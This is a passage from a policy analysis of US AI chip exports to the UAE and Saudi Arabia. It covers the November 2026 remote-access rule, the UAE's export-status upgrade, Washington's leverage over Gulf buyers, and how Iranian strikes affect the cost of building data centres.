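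Secure data centres also restrict who can enter. Adamson visited one in the UAE and found its controls robust in many ways. She said many of these data centres barred Chinese nationals. This makes it harder to place an agent inside, but an intelligence service can still bribe or threaten a technician from any country. Operators can reduce that risk by limiting how many people can reach the model weights and recording what they do.

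Equipment and ownership are also weak points. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted companies receiving large quantities of chips to cut financial ties to China and Russia and remove Chinese and Russian technology. A company building a major data centre with American chips should not, for example, have a Chinese investment firm among its owners or use networking equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another blacklisted Chinese manufacturer. Removing this equipment closes off one way for China to watch or enter the network, but hackers also exploit flaws in American equipment.

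None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from renting computing time through a shell company, because it would have a valid account and wouldn't need to break in. Even a secure data centre therefore depends on know-your-customer checks.

Export law now does little to protect model weights. The November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule's unenforced controls on them, as Morrison Foerster noted. Whether an American developer places weights in the Gulf therefore depends mostly on its own security policy and on whatever the two governments agreed.

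### Who would enforce the conditions

Adamson doubted that the Commerce Department could monitor these safeguards once the chips had arrived. Egan thought adequate guardrails would be "very difficult but not impossible", and possible only if the government committed substantial resources. BIS, which would do most of the work, is small for the task. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover export controls on every kind of technology worldwide, while the reported deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed alone were worth more than sixty times as much.

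BIS keeps export control staff in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods, according to the Federal Register notice that eased controls on the country in July 2026. Local staff can visit sites and follow up reports. But the same change allowed approved companies to import chips without individual licences, and BIS expected it to cut licence applications by about 50 a year across all types of goods. An application gives officials a chance to question a buyer before the chips leave. Without one, they depend more on checks after delivery, when the chips are harder to recover.

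Officials cannot watch every customer of every data centre, so companies do most of the checking. The government's role is to audit some of them and penalise cheating heavily. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also wanted legal guarantees from the host governments. Washington's main deterrent against seizure is the threat to refuse future licences. That threat works against leaks only if Washington detects violations and is willing to halt sales that American companies want to make.

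### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that closed much of the regulatory gap between owning chips and renting them. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) BIS must enforce the rule even though other agencies wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

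An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre in any foreign country that provides a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs. BIS will decide applications case by case rather than ban these exports outright.

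The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

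That limit is less than a tenth of one percent of the computing power at Colossus 2, and Humain's first order of 18,000 chips would be about sixty times the limit. The abandoned Diffusion Rule used the same unit and would have allowed most countries 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A Chinese company could still use several hundred H100s to do research, train small models or run models that are already trained, but it would need a licensed supplier to train anything near the frontier in a foreign data centre.

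Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- It applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that a network joins so that they can share resources and work as a unit. An operator cannot escape by dividing a customer's work among its connected buildings.
- It covers later changes of use. A data centre that imported its chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts to rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company.
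- Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership and control. This makes the ownership step of a know-your-customer check a legal duty.
- Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, which takes them to 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one risk losing access to American chips.

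BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their standing in the export system. These threats could give host governments a reason to police their own data centres.

A determined customer could still get around the limit. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, none of which would know the total. Training one large model across unconnected sites would be slow, but the company could run ten separate experiments or serve ten groups of users. A shell company with well-hidden owners could rent far more from a single seller. The rule covers exports and later transfers abroad, so it does not appear to affect chips that never leave the United States.

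Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt because BIS considered them a lesser threat to national security. The exemption spares ordinary businesses, but a social media company could rent a large cluster for its recommender and use part of it to train a language model, since the same chips can do both. The data centre would notice only if it could see how the customer was using the chips, and operators often cannot.

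The rule covers more kinds of work than the Carnegie proposal, but only above a certain size. A Chinese retailer running a customer-service chatbot on 1,000 H100s would need a licensed supplier, although Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep such customers on foreign clouds. A Chinese military contractor using 500 would fall below the limit, though other controls on military users might apply. The Carnegie proposal would forbid the contractor's work at any size. The test BIS chose is easier to enforce because an operator can calculate from its own records how much computing power it has rented out, but often has only the customer's word for the purpose. The case-by-case review could narrow the difference between the two approaches if BIS readily approved harmless uses.

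The rule should apply throughout the Gulf, although Saudi Arabia did not receive the favourable status granted to the UAE (Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, 2026). Humain therefore still needs a licence to import advanced chips, whoever its customers are. Under the rule, it would also have to apply again if, after delivery, it wanted to rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company.

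G42 and other approved companies in the UAE no longer need individual licences to import chips. But BIS said in July that approval did not exempt them from export rules based on who uses a product and for what purpose, including the remote-access rule. An approved Emirati data centre should therefore need a licence before it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, and so should an American cloud company operating in Abu Dhabi. For companies that no longer negotiate conditions for each shipment, the remote-access requirement is one of the main remaining legal barriers to Chinese use of their chips.

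## Whether chip exports gave Washington lasting influence

AI chips last only three to five years, so a Gulf company that fills a data centre with them in 2026 will have to replace them by about 2030. If every purchase needs an American export licence, Washington can set conditions each time and refuse the next licence to a buyer that breaks them.

The threat to refuse further exports works slowly, since chips already delivered keep running. It is strongest against a buyer that is still expanding. A company that has 35,000 chips and wants 600,000 would lose a great deal if refused, while one that already has all it wants can wait several years before a refusal hurts. Delivering chips in stages therefore preserves more influence than delivering them all at once.

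### What analysts wanted in return

The most detailed list of concessions, published by Lawfare, began with Gulf investment in Chinese AI. In 2024 the venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, joined a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. American investors face limits or bans on such investments, so Gulf money can replace theirs.

G42 had already made a concession of this kind in 2024, when it gave up its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This helped clear the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42. But the holdings then passed to a new investment vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon, who also controls G42, so Washington had separated the company from China without changing who controlled the assets.

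Carnegie called for Gulf data centres free of Huawei equipment. Lawfare called for Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services as well, though it described a complete break with Chinese technology as unrealistic. It cited TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government services platform, which uses Tencent's cloud, and a Saudi government data platform that Huawei is helping to build. CSIS describes TAMM as a joint project of G42, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both descriptions may be accurate, since one platform can use several suppliers, and that would make a promise to stop using Chinese technology hard to define and harder to check.

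Lawfare also called for the Gulf states to invest as much in AI infrastructure in the United States as American companies invested in the Gulf. It suggested they could also fund American cloud services in poorer countries, as G42 and Microsoft were doing in Kenya. Investing in the United States is less politically difficult for the Gulf states than keeping their distance from China, and it is easier for officials to verify.

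### Whether China would otherwise have supplied the Gulf

The Trump administration justified the deals partly by saying that China would sell chips to the Gulf if the United States did not. This is hard to reconcile with the hope of gaining leverage, because a threat to withhold American chips would have little effect if the Gulf could buy Chinese ones. If China could not supply the Gulf, Washington had time to hold out for better terms.

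The production estimates of 2025 favour the second possibility. Just Security cited public reporting that SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, had made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was forecast to make 300,000 more in 2025, plus 100,000 of the newer 910C. China's forecast output of these chips for 2025 was therefore smaller than the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE alone was reportedly going to import, and each Huawei chip was less capable than Nvidia's latest. The first planned deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, which Malaysia announced in May 2025, involved just 3,000. Just Security expected Chinese demand to exceed the country's production even if the estimates were too low.

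China has not closed the gap since. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated in June that China made 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and would make only 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. American production was rising fast, so the ratio could fall even if Chinese output grew.

CSIS called China a "viable alternative" for Gulf AI platforms and infrastructure. China's chips are less advanced, but it attaches fewer conditions to them and leads in AI models that anyone can download. The disagreement over whether China can compete is largely about what the Gulf is buying. A ministry that wants a chatbot can run a Chinese model on a small cluster, but no Chinese supplier is large enough to equip a company building a gigawatt campus. Chinese models can also run on Nvidia chips, so selling the hardware does not ensure that the customer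 will use American software.

Some arguments for exporting chips do not depend on an imminent Chinese offer. Janet Egan made one in her CNAS proposal to supply partners with subfrontier compute. Mohammed Soliman made another in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, which described a "compute marathon" in which the side with the most computing power leads. On this view, the United States should add capacity wherever reliable partners can host it. American cloud companies could use Gulf sites to serve Asia and Africa, and the first licences would give other countries a model to copy.

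Soliman counts chips in Abu Dhabi towards the American total. That is reasonable when an American company runs the chips for its own customers, but much less so when G42 owns them and decides who may use them. His proposed model also relied on published security standards that every buyer would have to meet, but six months later Washington took a different course with the UAE.

### How Washington used the lever, then loosened it

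Licensing was slow. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the first sales, in November 2025, only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, according to Just Security. The State Department hinted at continuing worries about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relations with China. By early July 2026 only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42, and Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated. The delays hurt the relationship, but they are also the clearest evidence that licences gave Washington bargaining power.

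On 10 July BIS moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, a group of NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of A:5 that does not belong to the multilateral regimes in which governments coordinate export controls. BIS still requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted the most important buyers. The table is based on the Federal Register text.

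| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, a state-backed AI investor | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the approved list |

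A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would be no more room for debate inside the administration about companies already on the list. That debate had slowed the earlier licences.

The government gave mostly military and commercial reasons. In the Federal Register notice, it cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It added that the UAE is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States and runs a capable export control system. Core42 welcomed the decision on security grounds. According to *US decision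 to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed commentary he considered inaccurate.

Just Security argued that Washington had given up control over compute, potentially one of its most valuable geopolitical assets, and received little in return. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. By the standard of Lawfare's list, Washington had obtained little beyond promises of investment.

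The criticism is slightly overstated, because G42's exemption is temporary. If G42 and Core42 are not US companies by 6 April 2027, they must reapply to stay on the list. The deadline gives Washington some hold over them for now, although the rule does not specify how much American ownership is enough. If G42 becomes American, regulators will have more direct authority over it, but it will also have a permanent place in the system meant to restrain it.

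BIS could also withdraw the whole rule without public consultation, which is how it issued it. In November it threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its new limits on Chinese remote access. But downgrading an ally is a public rupture, while officials can quietly delay a licence until they get what they want. Washington can still impose a severe penalty, but it has fewer of the small ones that suit everyday disputes.

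Financial ties between Emirati officials and the president's family have made the arrangement more fragile. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had "secretly bought a 49% stake" in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. According to Just Security, the stake cost half a billion dollars and was bought before the licences of November 2025. MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

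The order of events does not prove that the money influenced the licences or the rule, and the war gave the administration a separate reason to reward the UAE. But the ties give a future administration grounds to reopen the arrangement, and Just Security expected the political scrutiny to continue.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment, so Washington keeps its original leverage there. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. In November 2025 it had announced a much larger plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which Just Security described as a three-year programme.

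In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a comparatively modest next concrete step, with plans for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026). Work was to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts. About three fifths of the expansion would therefore serve an American company, which fits Soliman's argument better than a purely Saudi cluster would.

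Humain is preparing room for many more chips. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies have started on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain has also invited bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh that could double in size. At the Middle East Institute's rate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the Red Sea campus alone would hold 750,000, more than twenty times the limit in Humain's first licence. Advanced chips from both Nvidia and AMD need American permission, so Humain could not avoid that requirement by switching from one to the other. The more Humain spends on buildings before it has licences for the chips, the more a refusal would cost it.

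The UAE's new status also weakens Washington's position. Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel will ask for the same terms, and Saudi negotiators can now point out that the UAE got them without visibly breaking with China.

Congress could push the other way. After Jensen Huang's fall at Nvidia, leading members of both parties called for new chip controls, some through the annual defence bill. Soliman told Hancock that the agreements between governments would keep the existing deals on course. Sam Winter-Levy also expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, with closer attention to how customers use the chips and fewer grand announcements.

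### What the Gulf gained over Washington

Hosting data centres gives a government influence of its own. An American company that has spent billions on a site in Abu Dhabi cannot move it when the rules change. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host can tax the operator, require local partners and insist that certain data stay in the country. They compare a major host, or a group of them, to OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. A host with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power could do real harm if its threat to switch that share off were credible.

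Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that a host government may be able to legally compel a company to hand over data or change how it operates. Brookings also cautiously compares overseas data centres with Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced chips. It does not expect AI data centres to become as concentrated, but if training clusters that are slow to replace were built mostly in a few foreign countries, the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend them.

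American developers so far depend little on Gulf sites. About three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power was in the United States in 2025, and a developer that lost a Gulf site could shift some of its work home. The dependence would become serious if the Abu Dhabi campus grew to its planned size while American capacity remained fully booked.

CSIS described the relationship as asymmetric interdependence, in which the Gulf supplies energy, capital and sites and the United States supplies the technology. Writing shortly before the war with Iran, it thought official strategy underestimated how tightly this would bind Washington to a region it wanted to give less attention. It also warned that Iran and its allies could target data centres as they had targeted oil facilities. In 2019, drone strikes on two Aramco plants disrupted nearly half of Saudi oil production.

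### The Iranian strikes and the cost of building in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud company. Amazon reported structural damage and power cuts, and water from its fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. The Guards later threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video.

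Missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in the summer, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March, according to Just Security. The AI deals gave Iran American commercial targets within easy reach, though Gulf leaders had hoped they would strengthen the American commitment to their security. Brookings lists defences such as underground construction and drone jamming, but doubts that they would reliably stop a long campaign with cheap drones.

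Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, rejected the idea that the strikes had ended the region's ambitions. He thought Iran had tried to create hesitation and failed, because the reasons for building had not changed. Construction so far supports his view. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* found state-backed companies in the UAE still working on their huge campus. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported that in August Amazon still expected to launch its Saudi cloud project in 2026. However, finishing projects already under way is weak evidence of where companies will build next.

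Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model to estimate the value of a 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years in ten countries. Speed mattered most. A year's delay cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Before the war, they estimated that going from project approval to running chips took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. This small lead helped make a site in the UAE worth 3.5 percent more than an American one.

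The model then adds the effects of war:

| Assumption or result | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | 0.5% of capital spending | 1% of capital spending |
| Value of a UAE site compared with an American one | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Even the short war puts the UAE behind, but so narrowly that cheap Gulf capital or a delay in Texas could restore its lead. The long war drops the UAE from first place to sixth.

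The peacetime figure of 22 months is shaky because it probably depends on announced schedules or smaller projects. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, noted that nobody had yet built a site of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. GovAI also found that building and running such a site would cost about the same in the two countries, leaving aside differences in grid connection time. If the Emirati schedules were optimistic, the UAE had little advantage to lose.

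The assumed insurance rate may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold, to 5 percent of the insured value, which is five times the rate in their long-war case. An owner might insure only part of a site, and prices could fall if the fighting stopped. But a company that had to insure all of its chips at 5 percent would find the Gulf far less attractive than either scenario implies.
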